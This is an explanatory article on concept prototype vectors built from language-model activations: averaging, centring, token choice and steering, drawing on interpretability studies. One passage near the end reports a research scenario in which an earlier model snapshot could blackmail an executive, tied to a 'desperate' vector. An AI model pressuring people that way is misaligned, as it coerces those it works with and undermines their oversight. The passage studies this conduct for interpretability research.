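# Concept prototype vectors built from the hidden activations of language models

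## What a concept prototype vector is and how one is computed

A concept prototype vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as fear or honesty, inside a language model. To make one, researchers run the model on many texts that express the concept, record its hidden activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), and average them. They usually also subtract the average activations for other texts, to isolate what is particular to the concept. The two main uses of prototypes are probing and steering. In probing, a researcher compares the prototype with the model's activations on a new text to judge whether the concept is present. In steering, the researcher adds the prototype to the activations and observes how the model's output changes.

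In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built such vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging activations over short stories. They then tested the vectors on a different task, in which the model chose between pairs of activities, and ranked the activities on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

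### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) uses eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which have 28 to 42 layers and vectors of 3,072 to 5,120 numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each token's position, so each position carries a running total through the stack. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is a hidden activation. A hidden activation is written h(ℓ, t, x), where ℓ is the layer, t is the token position and x is the text.

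At the bottom of the stack the vector looked up for "bank" is the same in every text. It comes to depend on context through attention, the step in each layer that moves information between positions. Several attention heads work side by side in a layer. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, write what one head adds at position j as a weighted sum:

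z(j) = p(1)·v(1) + p(2)·v(2) + … + p(j)·v(j)

Here v(i) is a vector that the head computes from position i, and the weights p(i) are nonnegative and add up to one. The sum stops at j because of causal masking, which allows the activation at a token to depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The film was anything but dull", for example, the activation at "film" cannot reflect the verdict that follows. Only the activation at the final token can depend on the entire text, which is one argument for reading concepts there.

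In chat models, software places fixed tokens, called template tokens, around each message to mark who is speaking. In the format that Sofroniew and colleagues used, "Human:" comes before the user's message and "Assistant:" comes after it. The last token of a chat prompt is generally a template token that the user never typed, here the colon after "Assistant". The model predicts the first word of its answer from the activation at that position.

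### Three kinds of average

Suppose a researcher has settled on a layer and on a rule for getting one vector out of each text: the activation of the last token, say, or the mean over all tokens. Write h₁, …, hₙ for the vectors from n texts that express a concept C. The plain average is

μ(C) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The centred average subtracts the average over a baseline set of texts B, which may be general text or texts about many other concepts:

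p(C) = μ(C) − μ(B)

The difference in means sets texts with the concept against texts chosen because they lack it or express its opposite:

d(C) = μ(texts with C) − μ(texts without C)

The last two formulas are the same subtraction and differ only in the second set of texts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, calls the difference in means DiffMean. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) defines a steering vector by the same formula, with 50 texts on each side. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 matched pairs, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", subtracts within each pair and averages the results. This gives exactly the difference between the two averages, but pairing makes the two sets of texts more alike.

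The centred average and the difference in means also convert into each other. If a researcher centres two concepts on the same baseline and subtracts one from the other, the baseline drops out and the plain difference in means remains, as *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) shows for steering vectors on arithmetic-like tasks. When the baseline is the mean over K concepts, C among them, a line of algebra gives

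p(C) = ((K − 1) / K) × (μ(C) − the mean of the other K − 1 concept averages)

Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over their emotions, so K is 171 and the factor is almost one. Their "afraid" vector is in effect the difference between stories about frightened characters and stories about characters with the other 170 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever all the emotional stories have in common, including anything that marks a text as emotional. A different baseline would be better for distinguishing frightened text from unemotional text.

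### A worked example

Take a model whose activations have only three numbers. Two texts about a concept give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two baseline texts give (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The averages are

μ(C) = (3, 1, 1) and μ(B) = (1, 1, 1)

Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors a and b point the same way. It divides their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) by the product of their lengths:

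cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of the two averages is 5 / (√11 × √3), or about 0.87, where 1 means the same direction, so the raw averages of the concept texts and the baseline texts look alike. Their difference is (2, 0, 0), which is nonzero only in the first coordinate, the one that sets the concept apart. The second coordinate was 1 in every text, so it cancelled. The third was 0 in one concept text and 2 in the other, so it averaged to 1, the same as the baseline, and also cancelled.

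A researcher can test a new activation h by projecting it onto the prototype v, which measures how far h reaches in the prototype's direction. The projection is h·v / |v|. A new text with activation (3, 2, 1) has projection 3, the same as the concept average, and one with activation (1, 2, 1) has projection 1, the same as the baseline. Raw cosine similarity to the uncentred average (3, 1, 1) separates the two texts poorly, at 0.97 against 0.74. If the baseline is first subtracted from both activations and the concept average, the cosines are 0.89 and 0. Individual texts can overlap even when the averages differ clearly. For example, the concept text (2, 1, 0) and the baseline text (2, 1, 1) both have projection 2.

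Researchers use both projection and cosine similarity. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) projects activations from layer 20, averaged over the tokens of a response, onto trait vectors while a model plays games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) scores sentences from company reports and news by cosine similarity at each layer, then averages the scores over layers. The choice matters when a researcher compares a centred prototype with activations that still contain the baseline. The baseline adds the same constant to every projection, so it doesn't change the ranking of texts. It can change the ranking by cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the activation vector, because the baseline's effect on that length varies from text to text.

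To steer a model with the same vector, the researcher replaces h with h + α·v at chosen layers and tokens, where α sets the strength. The length of an averaged vector has no natural unit, so most methods rescale either the vector or the strength. Zeng and colleagues scale each vector to length one, and Sofroniew and colleagues state strengths relative to the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

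### Why activations need centring

The second coordinate of the example, which is equal in every text, represents a large effect in real models. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle; Zeng and colleagues report that their cosine typically deviates from zero by 0.016. Activations instead crowd into a narrow cone, an effect called anisotropy. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann drew 5,000 random pairs of activations per layer in 21 models. The mean cosine ran from 0.86 to 0.99 in the six models they present as representative, so even unrelated pieces of text looked nearly identical by this measure.

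The size of the common component varies between models. Zeng and colleagues studied three models that generate both text and images. In one of them, UniAR, the mean cosine between random text activations was 0.75 and fell to 0.17 after centring. In the other two it started at 0.51 and 0.36. The cause of the common component is unsettled. Holmström and colleagues list three proposed causes: a shift shared by all vectors, the dynamics of attention, and side effects of Adam, a standard training algorithm. A few outlier coordinates also contribute. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest values in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40 in the final layers, while values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach around 8,000. One coordinate that large can dominate any dot product. Subtracting a mean removes only the part of it that stays constant across texts.

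Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, showed that the common component can hide the differences between prototypes. They averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and checked which vocabulary items each average promoted most. Without centring, the top five were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean over a sample of general training text, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector "victorious" and "triumph". Centring also helped when they used averages to make GPT-J-6B perform simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Accuracy did not improve at every layer, and the degree of anisotropy did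 not predict where it would.

A difference in means needs no centring, because any constant offset appears in both averages and cancels. Centring matters for plain averages and for cosines between raw activations, but even there it does not always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares last-token activations for 169 demographic groups with survey data. The activations had very similar directions, scoring 0.95 on an index from 0 (random directions) to 1 (identical directions). Centring raised the overall correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301 at one layer, but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group on which it was tested. The paper leaves the activations uncentred because it needed the comparisons within types.

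Centring also changes the cosines between prototypes in a way that is easy to misread. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that cluster averages in the small model Pythia-160m had a mean cosine of 0.362 with one another before centring and 0.002 after it. The first number is evidence of a common component, but the second is much less informative. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal length after their mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(K − 1). This is −1 for two concepts, −0.1 for eleven, and close to zero for a large number, whatever the model has learned. Two centred prototypes may therefore point in opposite directions only because of the subtraction.

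### The assumption that concepts are directions

Averaging makes sense only if a concept leaves roughly the same mark on every text that expresses it. Most work in the field assumes that it does, and that the mark is a direction: the further an activation lies along it, the more of the concept is present. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Jorgensen and colleagues turn it into a formula for the activation of example i:

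xᵢ = αᵢ·f + b + vᵢ

The vector f is the concept's direction, and αᵢ is the amount of the concept in example i. The offset b is common to all activations, and vᵢ represents everything else in the text. If the vᵢ are independent and average to zero, the mean activation over many examples approaches α·f + b, where α is the average of the αᵢ. If the mean over general text approximates b, subtracting it leaves α·f, which is the prototype.

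Both conditions can fail. The condition on vᵢ is more likely to fail in practice, because averaging over more examples doesn't remove a property that the concept texts share and the baseline lacks. If all the frightening stories were set at night, the "afraid" vector would partly represent night. Sofroniew and colleagues found that content unrelated to emotion could affect their vectors. To correct for this, they found the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral transcripts varied most, using enough directions to cover half the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector. Their main findings also held without this step.

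Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, address the same danger when creating the texts. They take sentences from old books as templates and have a language model write two new passages from each, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, one pair describes a man who aims to reach a million followers this year and a woman who needs her followers to see something. Sharing a template makes grammar and vocabulary less likely to reveal which passage contains the concept. They use the texts to train classifiers, another way of fitting a direction, but the precaution applies equally to averages.

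### The four choices in every recipe

Computing a prototype requires choosing which texts to use, which tokens and layers to read activations from, and what to subtract. Four published methods show how much these choices vary.

| Recipe | Texts | Tokens | Layers | Subtracted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 1,200 short stories per emotion | All from the 50th onward | Mostly one, about two-thirds of the way up | All 171 emotions |
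| Zeng and colleagues | 100 pairs of short sentences | Last | Mainly ranges of four or eight, one vector per layer | The opposite pole, e.g. "sad" for "happy" |
| Jorgensen and colleagues | A dataset that shows the behaviour, e.g. fantasy stories | All | One | A sample of general training text |
| Wu and colleagues | 72 responses that contain the concept | All | One | 72 responses without the concept |

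Which tokens to read depends on the text. Zeng and colleagues can read the last token because each of their sentences ends in the decisive word, "happy" or "sad". In a story, the emotion may build up over several sentences and show at no particular token, so Sofroniew and colleagues average over tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotional content should be apparent. Researchers can also apply a prototype at a different position from those used to build it. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same emotion vectors to measure reactions to a user's message at the colon after "Assistant".

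The texts need closer scrutiny than they usually get. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contain the concept, and the model under study wrote those that do not, so the difference in means may reflect which model wrote the text as well as the concept.

"Last token" and "average" can each mean more than one thing. In most work on prototypes, the last token is the end of the prompt, but *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses the last of 128 tokens that the model generates and compares it with the mean over all of them. Averages also differ in their weighting. Taking one mean over all tokens from all texts gives long texts more weight than short ones, while averaging within each text first weights every text equally. Centring involves a similar choice. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026)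 subtracts the mean of the concept means, so that a concept with many examples does not influence the baseline more than the others.

### Names for the same object, and one for a different object

The literature has no agreed term for these vectors. A centred average or a difference in means may be called a concept vector, a steering vector, a DiffMean vector, an emotion vector or, by Jorgensen and colleagues, a distillation vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) computes one difference of means over response tokens and equates it with both DiffMean and the contrast used in CAA (contrastive activation addition), an earlier steering method. The same term can also refer to vectors computed in different ways. Hazenoot and colleagues, for example, derive their "concept vectors" from a non-linear predictor trained to recognise the concept, rather than from averages.

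The word "prototype" recalls prototype theory in psychology, which holds that people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical case. Abdelwahab and colleagues draw on that theory when they define a concept by a set of features that determine what belongs to it. The analogy fits the plain average best, since that average is the typical activation. A centred prototype describes how the typical case differs from a baseline, so it changes when the baseline does.

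Some language models have components that are also called prototypes. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces a model's output stage with a bank of vectors that start as random numbers and are learned during training. For each token, the model activates a few of these vectors, which contribute directly to its prediction of the next word. The *Prototype Transformer* (2026) also uses prototypes in its computation, spread over its layers. A concept prototype vector, by contrast, is a measurement that a researcher makes on a trained model, for a concept the researcher has chosen.

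### Where researchers disagree

Researchers dispute what a prototype captures. Sofroniew and colleagues forbade the model to use the emotion's name or its synonyms in the stories, so that the vectors would not merely detect words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the protocol with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Averages of these vectors can also be used to decode a story's emotion, on new topics and with the name banned. A story about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife can omit "desperate" and still be full of words that occur near it. Directions built from whole stories did better than directions built from the emotion words alone, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The success of static vectors weakens decoding as evidence that a model represents emotion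 concepts in any richer sense than a dictionary of word associations does. It does not weaken the steering results, since a word list cannot change what Claude prefers.

The remaining disputes are about method. Some researchers use the activation at the last token of the prompt, arguing that it contains the information the model needs for its answer. Others average over many tokens, arguing that the activation at a single position mixes the concept with the prompt template and the upcoming word. Some use one chosen layer, while others use a range of layers. Researchers also disagree about whether one average can summarise a concept that takes different forms in different texts, and about how much of a prototype stays the same when they reword the prompts or switch to another model.

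## The case for reading the last token of the prompt

Many researchers use the activation at the last token of the prompt to represent the whole text. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes this as one of two common choices, alongside the mean over the tokens of the response. The argument for the last token is that causal masking lets only that position draw on the entire prompt, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the activation there. On this view, a researcher who reads a concept at an earlier token may miss context that comes later, or detect information that the model never uses.

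### How earlier words reach the last position

In each attention head, every position produces three vectors from its current activation: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query q at the last position with the key k(i) at each position i, and turns the results into the weights p(i) of the sum given earlier:

p(i) = exp(q·k(i) / √d) / (the sum of exp(q·k(j) / √d) over all positions j up to the last)

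Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through one such step for the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The query at "please" is (1, 0), so d is 2.

| Token | Key | q·k | q·k / √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.309 | (0.1, 0.8) |
| order | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.440 | (0.9, 0.2) |
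| please | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.250 | (0.3, 0.4) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.50, 0.44), and three-quarters of the weight falls on the two earlier words. If the first word had the same key but the value (0.9, 0), the output at "please" would be (0.75, 0.19), even though the last word had not changed. A real model repeats this step in many heads and layers. From the second layer on, the earlier positions have already taken in context from earlier words, so the last position can collect partial results as well as single words.

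After the top layer, the model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of the last position's activation h and the candidate's learned output vector w, then adding a constant. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the candidates are actions that a customer-service system might take, and h is (1.0, 0.5). The candidate "lookup_order" has w = (2.0, 1.0) and scores 2.5, while "deny_request" has w = (−1.0, 0) and scores −1.0. Converting the scores of all four candidates into probabilities gives these two 64% and 2%. The activations at "refund" and "order" affect the scores only through what attention has already carried to the last token, "please".

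### Prompts that end by asking for the concept

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built their prompts around this argument in *Representation Engineering*. Each prompt contains an instruction to consider the amount of a concept in a text, then the text, then an unfinished sentence such as "The amount of happiness is". The next word has to be an amount, so the activation at "is" should reflect the model's estimate. They also tried reading the token "happiness", which gave high accuracy in the middle layers on a task of estimating how desirable scenarios are. On the same task, the last token gave high accuracy in both the middle and later layers. They made the last token their default for concepts. For behaviours such as honesty, they read every token of the response, because the model has to engage in the behaviour each time it produces a word.

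Their direction is closely related to a prototype. They subtract activations in pairs and take the direction along which the differences vary most, whereas a difference in means would average them. They tested a truthfulness direction found this way on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat picked the answer to which they gave the highest probability, they averaged 32.3%. Choosing by the direction raised the average to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples used to find it. The activations therefore held information about truth that the models' ordinary choices did not reflect. But asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised the average to 47.2%, more than half of the same improvement, so much of the gain may have come from posing the question differently.

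Later researchers have kept the technique, though some treat it as a way to fix a shortcoming of the last token. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that training does not teach the last token's activation to summarise a sentence. It cites PromptEOL, which asks the model to express a sentence's meaning in one word and reads the activation at the end of that request. This yields usable sentence vectors without further training. The success of such templates shows that a prompt can make the last token hold a summary, but it is only weak evidence that the last token of an ordinary text holds one.

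### A task compressed into one vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) supplied stronger evidence in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, because they intervened on the activation as well as reading it. A model that receives "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" can infer from the examples that it should name a colour, and answer "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues put a dummy query such as "Plum" in the final slot and saved the middle-layer activation at the last arrow. They then gave the model a real query and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one.

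Across 18 tasks, such as translating French words and naming capitals, models given the saved vector instead of examples kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was only 10–20%. When the vector conflicted with the prompt, the model's output usually matched the vector. In one test, the examples showed verbs changing into the past tense, but the inserted vector came from a task of adding "-ing", and the model gave the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model gave the correct answer for the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

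The vector at the last arrow encoded a rule. In LLaMA 7B, vectors for the same task lay close together whichever examples had produced them, so a vector for "name the colour" holds little information about apples or limes. It is a good guide to what the model will do next, though it records the text poorly. The whole answer to every task was also a single token, which Hendel and colleagues name as a limitation, along with the simplicity of the tasks.

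Follow-up work replaced the single vector with an average. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure as averaging the activations at arrow tokens over many prompts for a task, which gives an uncentred prototype of the task. Two other papers qualify the original result. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it nearly matches the accuracy reached with examples and beats the accuracy without them, so whether the examples were compressed into a vector has to be checked case by case. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples, but calls the mechanism poorly understood. It also reports that combining several layers and several arrows improves the vectors. The last arrow at one layer may lack some of the useful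 information, though averaging could also help just by reducing noise.

### Sentiment gathered at punctuation

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) traced how the last token of a longer text gets its information about positive and negative sentiment. In one of their tests, the model reads a short story in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation, and the model must complete a sentence such as "John feels very". The researchers replaced activations with those from a version of the story in which the characters' preferences were reversed, and measured how much less the model favoured the right word, "excited" or "nervous".

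Replacing the phrases about parties while leaving the commas after them untouched cut the leaning by 38%. Replacing only the commas cut it by 37%, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model had evidently stored the sentiment of each phrase at the punctuation mark after it. It relied on these marks more when the preferences were further from the question. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases before them when no extra text separated the preferences from the question, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

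The pattern also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, then removed the sentiment direction from the model's activations. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, almost half as much.

These results partly support reading the last token, because they show how it can obtain the gist of a long text from a few intermediate positions. But they also show that the gist exists earlier. In both experiments the prompt ended by asking for the sentiment, with "feels very" or "Review Sentiment:", so the sentiment was useful at the last position for predicting the next token. If the prompt had gone on to ask about the film's length instead, the commas in the review would have had exactly the same activations because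 of causal masking, but the last token might not have held the sentiment.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Tigges and colleagues with establishing the causal role of the sentiment direction, but argues that a single direction may not capture everything about sentiment. It varies the sentiment and how it is used while keeping the described event fixed, to look for differences beyond the shared direction.

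### The colon before the reply

In April 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues reported testing their story-based emotion vectors on prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, a user describes a break-in in progress and a phone that is almost dead. The vector for the intended emotion was generally active at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Assistant".

To check that the vectors were not reacting to vocabulary, the researchers changed only a number in a sentence. In one prompt, the user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either a safe 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" vector becomes more active for the larger dose, and the gap peaks at the colon. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions,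 so the difference has to come from combining the number with the drug. Word associations can decode emotion from whole stories, but they would be of little use here because the prompts differ by only one digit.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the colon with the punctuation mark that ends the user's message, using eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. One user is sure that weeks of chest pains are nothing to worry about, and another has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They had the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon correlated with those in the reply at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the user's final punctuation. Readings at the two positions correlated with each other at only 0.11. The reading for the "loving" vector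 rose at the colon in every scenario.

The activation at the colon carries information about more than the next word. Six of the eight replies begin with "I" and the other two with "That's", so the first word is a poor guide to whether the rest will be alarmed or cheerful. Yet the activation at the colon tracked the tone of what followed. Eight prompts are a small sample, though, and a correlation does not show that the reply gets its tone from the colon, since each token of the reply can also attend directly to the user's message.

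The researchers also wrote six versions of a scenario in which an earlier snapshot of the model could blackmail an executive, and ran each 50 times. The "desperate" vector was more active at the colon, the last token of the prompt, in the versions that led to more blackmail. It was also more active over the rest of the prompt in those versions.

### Access, preparation and summary

The case for the last token rests on three claims, which are that it has access to everything before it, that it encodes what the model needs for the next step, and that it summarises the text. The first claim follows from causal masking and attention, but the last token does not necessarily store everything it can access. In the three-token example, changing the value at "refund" to (0.67, 0.8) and the value at "order" to (0.5, 0.2) would change the output at "please" by only about 0.0001, even though both values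 differ considerably from the originals.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same last-token activation. In principle, this activation therefore identifies the entire prompt, but their algorithm for recovering exact prompts needs the activations at all positions. They leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that certain different prompts produce last-token activations so close together that the model cannot respond to them differently. They connect this to errors in counting and copying. The two results are compatible because the activations can differ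 by too little for the model to use.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, measured how much of a text can be recovered from a single last-token activation. They trained an adapter that converts the activation into input for a second language model, which then generates a reconstruction of the text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, this method recovered roughly half of the words. With Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones. The topic was preserved better than the wording. In a smaller model, the topic score was still at least 0.68 at 256 tokens, where word overlap was 0.30. One reconstruction correctly described a list of films submitted for the foreign-language Academy Award, but changed the 37th awards to the 80th and 18 films to 14. These results suggest that an ordinary last token keeps the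 subject of a passage and loses much of the detail, although a better decoder might recover more from the same activation.

A model has little need to store everything at the last token, because later positions can attend to earlier ones. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker was talking about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues to pick one of 15 emotions. It was right 71% of the time when characters expressed the emotion naturally and 39% of the time when they kept to a neutral topic. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. On other documents, though, its strongest readings fell on passages with little emotional content, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers propose that any lasting record of a character's emotion may be non-linear or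 implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, from which attention can retrieve it. An emotion could then be available to the model throughout a conversation but absent from the last token of a given prompt.

The claim about the next step has the best support, from the task vectors and from the readings at the colon. But it also means that a prototype built at the colon can mix the intended concept with the response the model is about to give. Suppose a fear prototype is the average activation at the colon over messages from frightened users, minus the average over neutral messages. If the model tends to reassure frightened people, the prototype will contain reassurance as well as fear, since neutral messages don't prompt reassurance. The prototype can also include the upcoming word if one set of prompts leads to a particular opening more often than the other.

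A template that names the concept gives the researcher some control over the model's next step, but it also changes what the model does. Zou and colleagues found that vivid examples of a concept did not guarantee a clear response on their own, and considered the wording of the task crucial. Their method is therefore well suited to testing whether a model can judge how happy a scenario is, but it gives much weaker evidence that the model registers happiness when nobody asks. The activation after "The amount of happiness is" is also used to predict a word for an amount, so the direction may partly represent "a lot". To check this, a researcher could apply the happiness direction to prompts that ask about the amount of danger. If it reliably scored dangerous texts higher than safe ones, it would be measuring quantity more than happiness.

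Sofroniew and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their prompts do not name the emotion and their vectors come from separate stories. Since the vectors were not built from these prompts, the results at the colon are better evidence for applying a prototype at the last token than for building one there. A researcher who wants a vector for what a text expresses, regardless of what the model is about to say, has reason to consider other tokens too. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* does this by averaging over generated text.

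## The case for averaging over many tokens

A frightened character in a story may check the lock twice, breathe too fast and drop a cup. No single word in the passage conveys all the fear, and the activation at each word also depends on unrelated factors, such as its grammatical role and the word likely to come next. Supporters of averaging argue that these factors change from token to token while the concept persists, so a mean over many tokens keeps the concept and removes most of the rest.

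A vector's activation on a single token can be misleading even when the vector works well overall. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt Anthropic's emotion vectors in the open model Gemma 2 27B and looked for the tokens in ordinary documents where each vector was most active. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Some of these peaks may be places where the model gathers information, like the commas that Tigges and colleagues studied, but a researcher cannot tell whether a peak is one of them by reading only that token.

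### What an average can cancel

Suppose the activation at each token, measured along the concept's direction, is the concept's contribution plus an accidental part with variance σ². If the accidental parts at any two tokens have correlation ρ, averaging over T tokens leaves an accidental part with variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / T)

With ρ = 0.2 and 100 tokens, the variance of the average is 0.208σ², about a fifth of the variance at one token. Using 1,000 tokens would lower it only to 0.2008σ². The remaining variance comes from properties that last through the whole text, such as topic or style, and only averaging over different texts can reduce it.

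Averaging over many texts reduces random effects in a prototype, even if it uses only the last token of each text. But it does not reduce an effect that accompanies the concept in every text, such as that of a typical first word of the reply. Averaging over a hundred positions in each text involves a hundred upcoming words, so any one of them has little influence.

### Building 171 emotion vectors

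Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over both tokens and texts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories of about a paragraph each. The topics included a neighbour who wants to install a fence and a tenant who receives an eviction notice. The researchers instructed the model to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. They read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the stories conveyed the emotion.

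The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the effects of topic can cancel. Suppose the average activation over the stories for emotion e and topic k is a(e) + t(k). Averaging over all the topics gives a(e) + t̄, where t̄ is the same for every emotion. Subtracting the mean over emotions removes t̄ and leaves a(e) − ā, where ā is the mean of a(e). The topics cancel exactly only if the effects of emotion and topic simply add. In an eviction story, a desperate tenant is more likely to have lost a job than a calm one, so the "desperate" vector can still partly represent unemployment.

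Starting the average at the 50th token excludes early activations, which cannot reflect an emotion that only becomes apparent later because causal masking hides later tokens from them. The average weights the story's remaining tokens equally.

The last step, removing the main directions of variation in neutral transcripts, targets differences between texts that have nothing to do with emotion. The researchers generated the transcripts as dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with instructions to leave out all feeling, even pleasantries. Some dialogues were about code, and others were about facts, office work or practical tasks. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations on these dialogues vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. If u₁ to u_K are the directions that together cover half the variance,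 the emotion vector after this step is

v = p − (p·u₁)u₁ − (p·u₂)u₂ − … − (p·u_K)u_K

Here p is the centred average and each u has length one. If p is (3, 1, 2) and the only neutral direction is (0, 0, 1), the result is (3, 1, 0). Suppose that angry stories have shorter sentences than calm ones. The "angry" vector would then partly represent short sentences. Centring cannot correct this, because it subtracts the same vector from every emotion's average. The last step removes the sentence-length component if sentence length is also a major source of variation among the neutral dialogues.

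The step also removes any emotional content that lies along those directions. Hollowell reports that it removed 18% of the vectors' variance in Gemma. In Claude, it smoothed out some of the fluctuation in readings from one token to the next. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a paper on legal simulation, applies the same step to vectors for 23 emotions, using 250 neutral stories. On held-out stories, the correct emotion then had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 12 by chance. This result supports the recipe as a whole more than this last step, because the vectors were compared with chance and not with the vectors before the step.

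Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounds from the stories probably remain, but they give two reasons to believe these do not dominate. First, in the original stories, each vector was most active at the passages that express its emotion or let a reader infer it. Second, when they steered the model with a vector and asked "What just happened?", it replied that it had no context for the question rather than inventing events from the stories.

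Neither check would reveal a bias that comes from the model that wrote the stories. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues showed in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) that the choice of writer matters. They ran two open models on two sets of stories, one written by each model, and looked for a direction among the emotion vectors that matches human ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is. The best correlations were 0.45 and 0.41 with one set of stories, and 0.17 and 0.21 with the other. Averaging over more stories by the same model would not remove this kind of bias.

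### Testing the vectors on preferences

A vector can separate emotions well without affecting what the model does, which is why the preference test by Sofroniew and colleagues matters. They calculated Elo ratings for 64 activities from 4,032 choices, covering every pair in both orders. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were at the tokens naming it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

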